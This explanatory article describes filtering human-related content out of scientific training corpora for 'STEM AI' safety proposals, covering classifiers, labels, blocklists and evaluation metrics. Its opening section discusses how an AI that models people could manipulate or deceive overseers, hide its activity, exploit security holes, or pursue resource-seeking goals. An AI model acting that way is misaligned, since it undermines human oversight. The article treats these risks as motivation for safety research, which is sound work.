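# Filtering human-related content out of scientific training data

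## What the filter is meant to remove, and why

Data filtering is the removal of chosen texts from a language model's training data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, routinely filter out spam, duplicates and garbled pages. Some proposals in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI, call for a system that knows a great deal of science and very little about people. They would need a more ambitious filter, one that finds and removes human-related content, meaning text that conveys how people behave, think, feel or live together. The filter would be applied to a scientific corpus, a training collection made mainly of research papers, abstracts, textbooks and technical documents.

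### Proposals for AI without human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons for wanting such a system. Much safety research at the time tried to have an AI learn what people want from their approval, choices or stated wishes. Kumar and Garrabrant use the term "human model" for what the AI learns this way, and for other attempts to model or imitate human thinking and behaviour. They asked the field to put more effort into designs that work without human models.

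Kumar and Garrabrant's first reason is that filtering makes human checks of a system's work more reliable. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and engineers inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI has no model of the engineers, a design that looks good to them is fair evidence of a good design. If the AI has learned what people approve of, the design may appeal to the engineers partly because it fits their tastes, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, so that the better the score, the less it shows about what the student knows. They describe this as the loss of an independent audit. Leaving people out of the training data doesn't completely restore that audit, because engineers who keep rejecting flawed designs and rebuilding the system will gradually select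 for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure from a system that models its inspectors.

Kumar and Garrabrant's second reason is bugs. The first powerful system may differ from the one its builders intended, and the worst errors seem to require information about people. A system with a good model of human psychology could more easily hide its activity from overseers, find a security hole they forgot, or manipulate them. They also raise two more speculative worries. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict goal-directed beings might come to contain one. They concede that the added risk from the second is probably small.

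The following year Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, named the idea "STEM AI" and included it among the proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). He describes a model that trains purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. Its builders use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internal workings) to check that it considers nothing else. He expects such a model to be much less able to trick people. He also suggests that modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one, so a system without human models might be easier to keep from forming goals of its own.

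Hubinger also has doubts about the approach. He thinks the best possible STEM AI, at the limit of training, would probably still have instrumental goals that set it against people, such as acquiring resources, which helps with almost any aim. If so, keeping it ignorant of people would remove a means of deception but not the conflict of interest. A model confined to science could also build a second model that isn't confined. He grants that protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous gains, but a STEM AI could not help align later systems with human wishes, since that work requires thinking about humans. It might even make matters worse by speeding up the technology that others need to build unsafe AI.

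Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even a task that seems to have nothing to do with people reveals a little about them, as a puzzle does about whoever composed it. A filter could therefore remove every text about people and still leave some trace of the people who wrote the rest. Kumar and Garrabrant also doubt that anyone can specify useful tasks precisely enough for a system that doesn't know what people generally want.

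Rohin Shah of DeepMind raised a different objection in a conversation with Garrabrant, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Overseers who give feedback on how a system reasons, not only on its results, put information about people into it. Shah thought that giving up this oversight could reduce safety more than keeping the system ignorant of people would increase it. He also preferred to treat human modelling as a matter of degree that depends mostly on the task, with physics requiring little of it and marketing a lot. He thought it unlikely that a system could be trained to reason well across the sciences in general without learning reasoning from humans.

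Neither proposal contains a text filter. Hubinger's model trains on problems, and Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a system unlikely to form human models is one trained in a computer-generated virtual world. A filter is needed when someone tries to build a STEM AI by training on a great deal of writing, the method that has so far produced the most capable general systems. The scientific literature contains the reasoning that Shah thought so hard to obtain otherwise, but also a great deal about people.

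### How a model picks up what its corpus carries

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe it as learning to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a body of unstructured text. The model reads a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. It then receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 2.3 when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

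That penalty doesn't distinguish wanted knowledge from unwanted knowledge. Consider the sentence "Volunteers who had agreed to a small request were more likely to agree to a larger one." A model that has learned something about how people respond to requests will predict "larger" with more confidence, so training strengthens whatever in the model encodes that knowledge. A model won't retain every sentence it reads, and it may learn almost nothing from a fact stated once. But because the objective applies to every subject, the surest way to prevent a model from learning about one is to leave it out of the training text.

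The worry about manipulation also applies to pretraining data. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) lists ways pretraining could make a model persuasive: the data include persuasive writing and instruction in how to produce it, and the ability to reason about people's mental states may help a model change their beliefs. These are plausible mechanisms more than measured effects, but they suggest that the filter should remove accounts of how minds work as well as openly persuasive prose.

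### What a scientific corpus contains

Soldaini and Lo, of the Allen Institute for AI, derived the widely used scientific corpus peS2o from papers indexed by the search engine Semantic Scholar. Its second version holds 38.97 million documents, of which about 8.2 million are full papers and the rest are titles with abstracts (*peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset*, 2023). The full papers make up only a fifth of the documents but 86 percent of the words, at roughly 4,400 words each against about 190 for an abstract. A filter can therefore catch most of the documents it targets and still miss much of the targeted text, if the documents it misses are full papers.

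The Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, takes scientific writing from three main sources. Its version of peS2o has 6.3 million full papers. PubMed Central, the US National Institutes of Health's archive of biomedical and life-science papers, supplies another 4.1 million. arXiv, an online repository strong in physics, mathematics and computer science, supplies about 320,000 full papers and 2.5 million abstracts.

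Kandpal and colleagues also report how many peS2o papers Semantic Scholar assigns to each field of study, and the counts show how far the corpus is from "pure" science. Medicine is the largest field, with 2.4 million of the 6.25 million papers in the training portion. Psychology has about 364,000, compared with 413,000 for physics, and sociology has 137,000. Psychology, sociology, education, business, economics, political science, linguistics, history, law, philosophy and art together account for 1.37 million labels. Because a paper can have several labels, these eleven fields cover between 6 percent of the papers (if all the papers in the other ten fields are also labeled psychology) and 22 percent (if no paper has more than one of these labels).

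Dropping those fields would be easy. The trouble is that knowledge of people doesn't stay inside them, as three invented but ordinary papers show.

A psychology paper tests whether volunteers change a correct answer after hearing a confident partner give a wrong one. Nearly every paragraph explains how one person can sway another.

In a paper on a clinical trial comparing two drugs for high blood pressure, most of the text covers doses, chemistry and statistics. But the methods section explains how the doctors persuaded patients to enrol, the results record that many stopped taking their tablets once they felt well, and a table gives the patients' answers to a questionnaire about mood.

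A physics paper models a crowd leaving a stadium by treating pedestrians as particles that repel one another, and it describes their movement in terms used for fluids, such as density, flow and pressure. A search for psychological terms might find nothing in the paper, even though its equations encode how much distance strangers keep, how readily they follow the person ahead and what they do when they are frightened.

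### From a definition to a filtered corpus

The filter starts with a written definition of human-related content, precise enough that two readers would usually agree on whether a clinical trial counts. Readers then apply the definition to a sample of documents and label each as human-related or not. Developers use some of these labeled documents to build the filter and set others aside to test it.

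The next step is to score every document in the corpus. The simplest score is yes or no, depending on whether the document contains a term from a blocklist, a list of words that flag a document for removal or review. A classifier, a model trained on the labelled examples, instead gives each document a number, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to belong to the target. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. At a threshold of 0.9, the filter would probably remove the psychology paper and keep the other two. At 0.2, it might remove all three, along with many papers on animal behaviour or robot navigation.

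After filtering, people can read fresh samples of both the removed and the kept documents to measure how well the filter sorted the text. Developers can also train a model on the kept documents and test it for knowledge about people. This test is closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant care about, but it requires a training run, and developers can't tell from a disappointing result which documents caused it.

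### Precision, recall and F1

Each decision of the filter has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a target document that the filter removes, and a false positive is a harmless one that it removes by mistake. A false negative is a target document that it leaves in the corpus, and a true negative a harmless one that it rightly keeps. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 papers, of which 1,200 are human-related, and a filter sorts them like this:

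| | Human-related | Not human-related |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,080 true positives (TP) | 360 false positives (FP) |
| Kept | 120 false negatives (FN) | 8,440 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of removed papers that belonged to the target, and recall is the share of target papers that the filter removed. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

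- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 1,080 / 1,440 = 0.75
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 1,080 / 1,200 = 0.90
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 1.35 / 1.65 ≈ 0.82

Plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions, would mislead here. This filter's accuracy is 95 percent, but a filter that removed nothing would still score 88 percent. F1 can also mislead, because it treats the two kinds of error alike. A second filter that removed 1,000 papers, 900 of them human-related, would have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.75. Its F1 would be the same 0.82, but it would leave 300 human-related papers in the corpus, compared with 120 for the first.

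For a STEM AI, the human-related papers that a filter misses matter more than the harmless ones it removes. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if human modelling is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, which would require a filter with very high recall. Even a filter that caught 95 percent of the psychology papers in the Common Pile's version of peS2o would leave about 18,000 of them, or roughly 100 million words if they are of average length. Kandpal and colleagues repeated peS2o six times in the training mixture for their one-trillion-token model, so a model trained the same way would see each missed paper six times.

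### Evidence from other subjects

Nobody seems to have published a filter for human-related content, measured the precision or recall of one, or trained a model on its output. Existing work covers other subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removing hazardous biology from pretraining data with filters that deliberately took out too much so that false negatives stayed low. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge a developer might want to exclude, and found that hiding individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than dropping whole documents. Both targets have a specialist vocabulary that a filter can catch, which the paper on the stadium crowd would lack.

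## Deciding which scientific texts count as human-related

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels on its training examples, including the mistakes. If the people labelling those examples mark the paper on the stadium crowd as harmless because it is physics, the classifier will give similar papers low scores. Lowering the threshold won't help much, because a threshold low enough to remove the crowd paper would also remove a great many others. Testing won't expose the problem if the same people labelled the test documents, because keeping the crowd paper will count as correct.

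OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, ran into this problem while building a classifier that sorts works by type, such as articles and reviews. One improvement to the classifier lowered its agreement with the existing labels. The developers investigated and found that the classifier was right and the existing labels were wrong. They would have discarded the improvement if they had assumed the labels were correct.

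The definition of human-related content has to come first. A one-line definition isn't enough because it leaves open whether a single sentence about people makes a paper human-related, and whether a table of blood pressures counts.

### Four ways people enter a paper

People are the subject of study in psychology, sociology and much of economics. A paper on conformity or marriage patterns is human-related by any sensible definition.

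People can also be a source of data, as in clinical trials, surveys and human genomes. Whether these data count as human-related depends on what they describe rather than on whether they came from a person. A model could learn how people behave from answers to a questionnaire about mood or a record of which patients stopped taking their tablets, but not from a stretch of DNA.

In other papers, human behaviour is a modelling assumption. An economist may assume that buyers choose the cheapest offer, an epidemiologist that people stay at home when deaths rise, or a traffic engineer that drivers brake a second too late. Such a paper may report no observations of real people and may describe the behaviour in a single equation, but that equation is still a small human model, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out. Some of these models, such as the perfectly rational buyer, are so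 crude that they would teach a system little about real people.

Finally, every paper contains some trace of its authors, who explain why they took up a problem, answer the objections they expect from reviewers and thank their colleagues. A filter that works on whole documents has to leave these traces in, because removing every paper that contains them would remove the whole corpus. Developers could cut the acknowledgements wherever the section headings survive, but the argument runs through the entire text and can't be cut the same way.

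The filter's purpose helps to rank the other three kinds. If the aim is to keep a system from misleading its overseers, a survey of whom people trust matters a great deal, and a human genome hardly matters.

### Six abstracts under three rules

Consider six invented abstracts of ordinary types:

1. Brain imaging: volunteers in a scanner choose between a small payment now and a larger one next month, and activity in one brain region predicts their choice.
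2. Genome study: a comparison of DNA from several hundred thousand people finds variants that are slightly more common among those who stayed in education longer.
3. Zebrafish development: switching off a gene deforms the embryo's heart. The last sentence adds that some families with an inherited heart defect carry mutations in the human version of the gene.
4. Protein folding: a simulation follows a bacterial protein as it folds.
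5. Epidemic model: equations describe an infection spreading through a city whose inhabitants cut their contacts as reported deaths rise.
6. Interface design: operators in a control room notice an alarm sooner when it appears in a new position on the screen.

A strict rule counts a paper as human-related only if its main subject is how people behave, think, feel or live together. A middle rule also counts papers that report or assume something about these topics, whatever their main subject. A loose rule counts any paper that involves people, even if only as a source of biological data.

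| Abstract | Strict rule | Middle rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain imaging of decisions | remove | remove | remove |
| Genome study of education | keep | remove | remove |
| Zebrafish development | keep | keep | remove |
| Protein folding | keep | keep | keep |
| Epidemic model | keep | remove | remove |
| Interface design | keep | remove | remove |
| Share removed | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

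These abstracts are deliberately hard to classify, so the percentages don't estimate anything about a real corpus, but they do show how much the result depends on the rule. The strict rule keeps the interface paper, which explains how to direct an operator's attention. That is a bad paper to leave in if engineers will watch the finished system through a similar screen. The loose rule removes the zebrafish paper because of one sentence about inherited heart defects. It would also remove much of the Common Pile's version of peS2o, because medicine alone accounts for 38 percent of the papers and most medical research involves people somehow.

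The middle rule fits the definition best but is the hardest to apply. Reasonable readers could disagree about the genome study. Years of schooling are a social outcome, but the abstract contains little more than the finding that people differ in how long they stay in school and that these differences are associated with certain variants.

### Ready-made labels for scientific papers

Labelling papers by hand is slow, and most papers already have labels assigned for other purposes. Developers could save a great deal of work if one of these matched their rule.

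The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) indexes biomedical articles with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a fixed vocabulary arranged as a tree. NLM's *Humans MeSH Descriptor Data 2026* (2026) defines the MeSH term "Humans" as members of the species *Homo sapiens*. "Humans" is a check tag, a term for something so common that indexers used to tick a preprinted box for it. Indexers add check tags even when an article only mentions the concept, according to *Check tags*, an archived training page. NLM's *Check Tags* also requires the "Humans" tag on any article marked with an age group, so a study of child behaviour should always have it.

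The tag therefore works like the loose rule. It would catch nearly every biomedical paper with people as its subject or source of data, but it doesn't distinguish a study of persuasion from a trial of a blood pressure drug. It is more useful for finding papers that are probably safe to keep. However, "Humans" sits beneath "Animals" in the tree, so a developer who kept the whole animal branch to save the zebrafish research would keep the human studies too. NLM changed its search engine, PubMed, for a similar reason, so that a search limited to animals no longer includes the terms beneath "Animals".

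Two branches of MeSH come closer to the target. One covers psychiatry and psychology, and the other covers anthropology, education, sociology and social phenomena. An article usually carries several headings, so filtering by these branches could also catch some papers whose main subject lies elsewhere, such as a drug trial that also measured patients' mood. The psychology branch includes animal behaviour, but developers could keep animal-only studies by removing only papers that also carry the "Humans" tag. This combination would probably come nearest to the middle rule, at least for medicine. It would still miss a paper on an epidemic model if the paper had no heading for its assumption about contacts.

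MeSH headings exist only for articles in MEDLINE, NLM's index of biomedical journals, so most physics and engineering papers have none. Human indexers assigned the headings for decades, but an algorithm took over in 2022, according to NLM's *Use of MeSH in Indexing*, so the headings on recent articles don't reflect a human reader's judgement.

On arXiv, authors choose a category for each paper and moderators can change it. Four categories look promising:

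- q-bio.NC (neurons and cognition) would hold the brain-imaging paper, but it also holds models of single nerve cells and of insect brains.
- physics.soc-ph (physics and society) is the best existing label for behaviour as a modelling assumption. The stadium crowd would probably be there, next to work on power grids and abstract networks.
- econ (economics) consists mostly of papers about people's choices, or of theory that assumes something about them.
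- cs.HC (human-computer interaction) would hold the interface paper, and a developer could drop nearly all of it.

Removing all four would still miss some human-related papers, because a paper's category depends partly on which readers its authors hoped to reach. The epidemic model could just as easily appear under q-bio.PE (populations and evolution), and a test of how well chatbots persuade people might be in cs.CL, the category for language processing.

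### Field classifiers and their accuracy

The Common Pile counts come from Semantic Scholar's field labels, which cover all the sciences. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developers trained the classifier that assigns them. They labelled journals and conferences by hand and gave every paper the labels of the place that published it, so a study of how doctors persuade patients, published in a medical journal, became a training example of medicine. The classifier can give a paper more than one of 23 fields, but 60 million of the roughly 205 million papers on the platform in January 2023 had no field. A filter that removes papers by field has to either keep or drop all of these.

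MacMillan and Feldman report in *New open source field of study classifier S2FOS* that the classifier was correct on 86 percent of 500 papers. The test was lenient, because annotators listed every field they thought reasonable for a paper and the classifier passed if any one of its labels was on the list. If the annotators listed medicine and psychology and the classifier returned only medicine, the answer counted as correct, but a filter for psychology would have missed the paper. The 86 percent figure therefore gives little idea of such a filter's recall.

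OpenAlex sorts works much more finely, into 4,516 topics grouped under 252 subfields and 26 fields. A few people could read the whole list and mark the human-related topics within days. According to OpenAlex's *Topics*, each work gets up to three topics but only one primary subfield, even if it touches several subfields, as a paper on the statistics of cancer trials does. Developers would catch more papers by checking all three topics than by checking only the first. About 10 percent of works have no topic.

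In October 2026, OpenAlex replaced its classifier with a language model trained on two million works labelled by another model, Claude Opus 5.5. On a random sample of works, the new classifier's main topic matched the choice of two AI judges 81.7 percent of the time and its field matched 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 24.8 and 44.0 percent for the old classifier. OpenAlex warns that this test favours the new model, because the judges chose the topic that best fitted the title and abstract, which is what the new model was trained to do. The old one was trained to predict which citation-based group of papers a work belonged to. On arXiv papers, agreement with the authors' own category rose less, from 75 to 83 percent.

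A scientific corpus may also include general web pages, which carry no such labels. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. None of the topics is psychology. Mental health falls under "Health", and "Social Life" covers family, friends, relationships and community. Removing "Social Life" would take out 4.8 percent of the paper's web corpus, but pages about people would remain under politics, religion, entertainment and crime. Keeping only "Science & Technology", which makes up 4.1 percent, would be safer. However, each page gets only its most prominent topic, so a biology page with a section on human courtship would stay in.

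WebOrganizer's topic classifier has a published accuracy of 93.5 percent, which is how often it agreed with the much larger language model that labelled its training data, counting only pages where that model was at least 75 percent confident. The figures for the three classifiers can't be compared, because one set of developers checked against human labels and the other two mainly against labels from AI models. None of the developers checked how many human-related texts a filter built on their classifier's labels would miss.

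Filtering by field labels alone gives much the same result as the strict rule. A filter that dropped the social sciences would be meant to remove the brain-imaging paper from the six abstracts, but it could easily keep the epidemic model as mathematics and the interface paper as computer science. Anyone who wants to apply the middle rule will have to label documents specifically for it.

### Grades instead of yes or no

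Annotators could grade each document from 0 to 3 instead of choosing among the three rules. A document would get a 3 if human behaviour, thought or social life is its main subject, a 2 if it reports or assumes something about these, a 1 if people appear in some other way, and a 0 if they don't appear. The brain-imaging paper gets a 3, the genome, epidemic and interface papers get a 2, the zebrafish paper a 1 and the protein paper a 0. Removing only grade 3 gives the strict rule, removing 2 and above the middle rule, and removing 1 and above the loose one. Developers can then see how much text each rule would remove before choosing one, without paying for the labels again. Grades also fit Shah's view that human modelling is a matter of degree.

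A grade is easy to confuse with a classifier's score, which can measure something different. OpenAlex's score is the probability that a topic is the *main* topic of the work. A paper on an epidemic model could include three pages on how fear changes people's habits and still score close to zero on every behavioural topic, because it is so clearly about epidemics. Those scores would be accurate for the main topic but would not show that the paper also discusses behaviour.

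### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling that people used to do. A developer writes instructions, the model reads each document and returns a label, and people check a sample. A commercial model can label tens of thousands of abstracts for a few hundred dollars. Vague instructions are a danger because the model will still return labels.

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) trained one field classifier on labels from OpenAI models. The prompt listed 23 fields without defining them and asked for all that fit. A name alone may be enough for geology, but without a definition of "human-related", a model would have no rule for labeling the genome study and might label it differently the next time.

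Wettig and colleagues took more care with their topic definitions. They had a model label sample pages using a draft, read the results, then revised the definitions and added rules for ambiguous cases. Their final prompt includes five worked examples, each a page that could plausibly belong to two topics, with an explanation of the right answer. They also shuffled the topics and examples for every page, because their order affects the model's choice. A second run with a different shuffle agreed with the first on 98 percent of the pages where the model had been confident. Agreement was probably lower on the pages where it was uncertain.

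The worked examples in a prompt for identifying human-related content should come from the hard cases. Explaining why the epidemic model counts and the zebrafish paper doesn't will help more than including ten examples from social psychology.

### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who label the same documents independently will show whether the definition is clear enough to use. Their raw agreement, the share of documents on which they gave the same label, is a poor measure, because they would agree on many documents by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

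κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned their labels at random, keeping the same number of each. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose Anna and Ben each label the same 100 abstracts. They agree that 20 are human-related and 65 are not. Anna alone marks another 10 as human-related, and Ben alone marks another 5, so Anna marks 30 in total and Ben marks 25.

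- p_o = (20 + 65) / 100 = 0.85
- p_e = 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60
- κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63

By a common rule of thumb that is fair to good, and values above 0.8 are very good. The correction for chance matters most when the target is rare. Suppose that in 100 abstracts from a corpus of mostly physics and chemistry, Anna and Ben mark the same 2 abstracts, Anna alone marks another 8 and Ben alone another 7. They still agree on 85 of the 100, but p_e is now about 0.83 and kappa falls to about 0.13, so their agreement is only slightly better than chance. For graded labels, a weighted version of kappa penalises a disagreement between 1 and 3 more heavily than one between 2 and 3.

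If kappa is low, it usually makes sense to improve the definition before looking for better annotators. If Anna and Ben disagree mainly about papers that use people as a source of data, the instructions need another sentence about those papers. A high kappa is only limited evidence that the labels are correct, because annotators can agree and both be wrong. To make a test set for its classifier of work types, OpenAlex had three language models from different families independently label 1,000 works, and reports a kappa of 0.90. But it is easier to tell whether a work is a review than whether it conveys how people think. Models trained on much the same text may also make the same errors, such as assuming that everything in a physics journal is about physics. People should therefore provide some of the labels, especially for the hard cases.

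### Cutting medicine out of biology

Rathi and Radford had to draw such a line because they wanted models that knew biology but no medicine. Field labels would have been little use, since MacMillan and Feldman give biology and medicine as an example of fields that are hard to tell apart in practice. Rathi and Radford wrote their own definition of medicine, based mostly on the topics in three sets of medical exam questions and focused on information that could be useful in a clinic.

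| Counted as medicine | Not counted as medicine |
|---|---|
| Symptoms, diagnoses and treatments | Everyday references to the body |
| Medical devices, procedures and the drug industry | Cosmetic surgery, wellness and meditation |
| Human physiology | Animal behaviour and cognition |
| Virology, immunology, pathology and disease | Public health and epidemiology |
| Neurology and its disorders | Psychiatry, mental illness and psychology |
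| Medical genetics | Other genetics and biochemistry |
| | Health policy and education |
| | Pregnancy and childcare |

Several of these choices are debatable. Medical licensing exams cover psychiatry and pregnancy, so the exams alone don't explain why both are on the right. But the list makes the choices explicit, and an annotator can use it to decide most of the awkward cases. A filter for a STEM AI would have to reverse much of the list. It would remove psychology and mental illness first, but could keep most of virology and physiology. A filter built to Rathi and Radford's definition would leave nearly all human-related content in place.

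They also had to decide how much medical content a document needed to count as medical. The criterion in their labelling prompt was whether a text was "explicitly focused on" medical science or research, which is close to the strict rule. The resulting classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents in a collection of educational web pages. Their token-level classifier found at least one medical token in about 77 percent of the same documents, so a rule that excluded any document with a trace of medicine would have removed most of the collection.

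Rathi and Radford checked whether filtering had weakened the models in biology, the most closely related subject they wanted to keep. Models trained with token filtering did slightly worse on biology questions and no worse on the rest of science. A filter for human-related content would need similar tests on closely related subjects, such as animal behaviour, neurology and the spread of disease.

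## Keyword and metadata filters

A blocklist takes fewer resources to build from labelled documents than any other filter. Searching text for a few thousand terms takes so little computing power that developers can do it for hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* describes a blocklist for hazardous biology in enough detail that others could use the same method to build one for human-related content.

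### Building the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist

The developers wanted to remove proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Experts had already sorted papers into two sets, 24,453 that contain such knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. After setting some aside for testing, the developers made their keyword list from 15,231 papers in the first set.

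1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each of the 15,231 papers and listed its specialist terms, such as the names of organisms, compounds and methods. Its instructions ruled out words that many sciences use ("data", "experiment") and words that the pandemic had made common ("lockdown").
2. The same model then judged each term by itself and discarded it unless it was relevant to biological risk.
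3. The developers kept a term only if the target papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its occurrences. A term found in 30 target papers and 45 general biology papers would just pass, since 30 / 75 = 0.40. They settled on 40 percent after trying a range of values on a separate set of labelled papers.
4. The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains two or more of them.

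A random sample of the list includes "phlebovirus" and "canarypox virus", but also "bioinformatics" and "Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium", a nutrient solution for growing many kinds of cells. These general terms are on the list because the 40 percent rule allows most of a term's occurrences to fall outside the target.

The developers tested the list on two sets of documents:

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
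|---|---|---|
| Expert-sorted papers, some rewritten as lectures, articles or exams | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The blocklist has excellent recall but poor precision. In the first test, the figures imply that it flagged slightly more than half of the harmless documents, most of which were general biology. The drop in precision in the second test is partly an artefact, because the added web documents were all ones that the blocklist had already flagged. Every harmless one therefore counted as a false positive, and the test could not reveal any web documents that the list had missed.

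On the real training data, the blocklist flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million web documents, and 9.36 percent of the documents for annealing, a short final stage of training on higher-quality text. The annealing data matter more for a scientific corpus because they include 31 million documents from peS2o. Most of the 8.3 million flagged annealing documents came from peS2o, so the blocklist must have flagged between 13 and 27 percent of it.

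One version of the filter removed everything the blocklist flagged. In another, a classifier reviewed the flagged annealing documents, which cut the share removed to 4.96 percent. Even after this review, the filter removed some harmless documents, including a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament cut short by covid, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. A classifier can prevent removals like these, but it reviews only what the blocklist flags, so a two-stage filter can't have higher recall than its blocklist.

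### Why pathogens are easy to list

A paper on canarypox virus has to name the virus so that other laboratories can repeat the work. The name has no other meaning in everyday language or physics. The paper will usually also name the virus's genes, the cells it infects and the reagents used to study it. If a filter's keyword list lacks one of these names, it may well include two others.

Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, measured how distinctive the vocabulary of each science is, using 12 million abstracts from 293 subfields. They scored each word for each subfield like this:

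score = log( P(word | subfield) / P(word) ) / −log P(word, subfield)

A score of 1 means the word and the subfield always occur together, and 0 means they are unrelated. Biology had some of the most distinctive words, such as "treg", "cd4" and "th2" in immunology.

Lucy and colleagues then used a language model to separate the meanings of common words, and scored each meaning separately. Mathematics, technology, physics and economics gained most from this, because they often give ordinary words a special meaning. "Bias" had a distinct meaning in statistics, optoelectronics, climatology and cognitive psychology. In monetary economics, the words that gained most included "liquid", "movement" and "turbulence". A blocklist that used these words to filter out economics would also remove research on fluids.

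### The same recipe for human-related content

To repeat this method, developers would extract terms from papers that annotators had graded 2 or 3 for human-related content, then compare how often each term occurs in those papers and in papers graded 0 or 1.

The names of psychological questionnaires would easily pass the 40 percent rule. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) lists many of them, including the Need for Cognition Scale, the Self-Monitoring Scale and the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) lists and defines 109 psychological constructs. Developers could add both lists directly to the blocklist. Both papers are in computing, so a filter based on field labels might keep them, but a blocklist would catch them.

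Abbreviations of psychological scales are less useful as keywords than the full names because they can have other meanings. "SMS" can mean the Self-Monitoring Scale or a text message, and "NFC" can mean Need for Cognition or near-field communication, which bank cards use. "LOCUS" is a questionnaire on locus of control, but in genetics a locus is a position on a chromosome.

Full diagnostic terms, such as "generalised anxiety disorder" and "borderline personality disorder", would also be specific enough to filter on, but single words from such terms often wouldn't be. For example, "depression" can mean a mood disorder, an area of low air pressure or, in chemistry, the lowering of a freezing point.

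The most basic words for describing people have the same problem. These invented sentences are typical of papers that contain nothing about human behaviour:

| Word | Field | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| behaviour | materials science | Below −40 °C the steel shows brittle behaviour. |
| memory | computing | The sort fails when the list no longer fits in memory. |
| attention | computing | Each layer of the model has sixteen attention heads. |
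| stress | materials science | The weld cracked at a stress of 300 megapascals. |
| agent | materials science | A coupling agent binds the glass fibres to the resin. |
| population | physics | The pulse moves half the population to the excited state. |
| network | physics | Water molecules form a network of hydrogen bonds. |

If "stress" and "behaviour" were both on the list, these two words alone would flag a large part of the research on mechanical strength.

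Whether a word passes also depends on the comparison papers. Suppose "stress" appears in 15 percent of human-related papers and 15 percent of all others, so it doesn't distinguish them. With 10,000 human-related papers and 30,000 others, 25 percent of the papers containing the word are human-related (1,500 of 6,000), and the rule drops the word. With 10,000 of each, the share is 50 percent and the rule keeps it. Developers should therefore compare the rates at which a word appears in the two groups, or sample both groups in the proportions of the real corpus. The comparison papers also need to cover every science in the corpus. If they were all biology papers, "attention" might pass, and the filter would remove much of the recent research on neural networks.

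Some phrases, such as "working memory" and "peer pressure", are much better filter terms than "memory" and "pressure" alone. But "social network" often appears in physics papers about abstract graphs, and plenty of writing about people uses no fixed phrases.

The six abstracts from the previous section show what such a list would miss. The genome study would probably contain "educational attainment", the usual term for years of schooling. The epidemic model abstract mentions an infection, a city, contacts and deaths, but none of these words would pass the rule. The interface abstract mentions operators, an alarm and a screen, and "operator" is a common word in mathematics. The full interface paper would be easier to catch because its methods section probably describes participants who filled in a questionnaire, but the full epidemic paper might add only more equations.

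A human-related blocklist would be good at finding research that measures people with named instruments, but would often miss research that describes or assumes ordinary behaviour. The *Deep Ignorance* list's 98 percent recall depends on the vocabulary of virology, so it gives little reason to expect the same here. More than 90 percent of documents in *Deep Ignorance* needed no review by the classifier, but in a corpus with as much medicine as peS2o, a human-related list with good recall might send half the papers to review.

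### Counting terms or measuring density

A rule that counts terms applies the same threshold, such as two terms, to a short abstract and a long paper, although the paper has many more chances to meet it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, allowed for length in an experiment at Anthropic. They compiled a list of named entities (names of particular things) connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and scored each document by density, the share of its text made up of those names.

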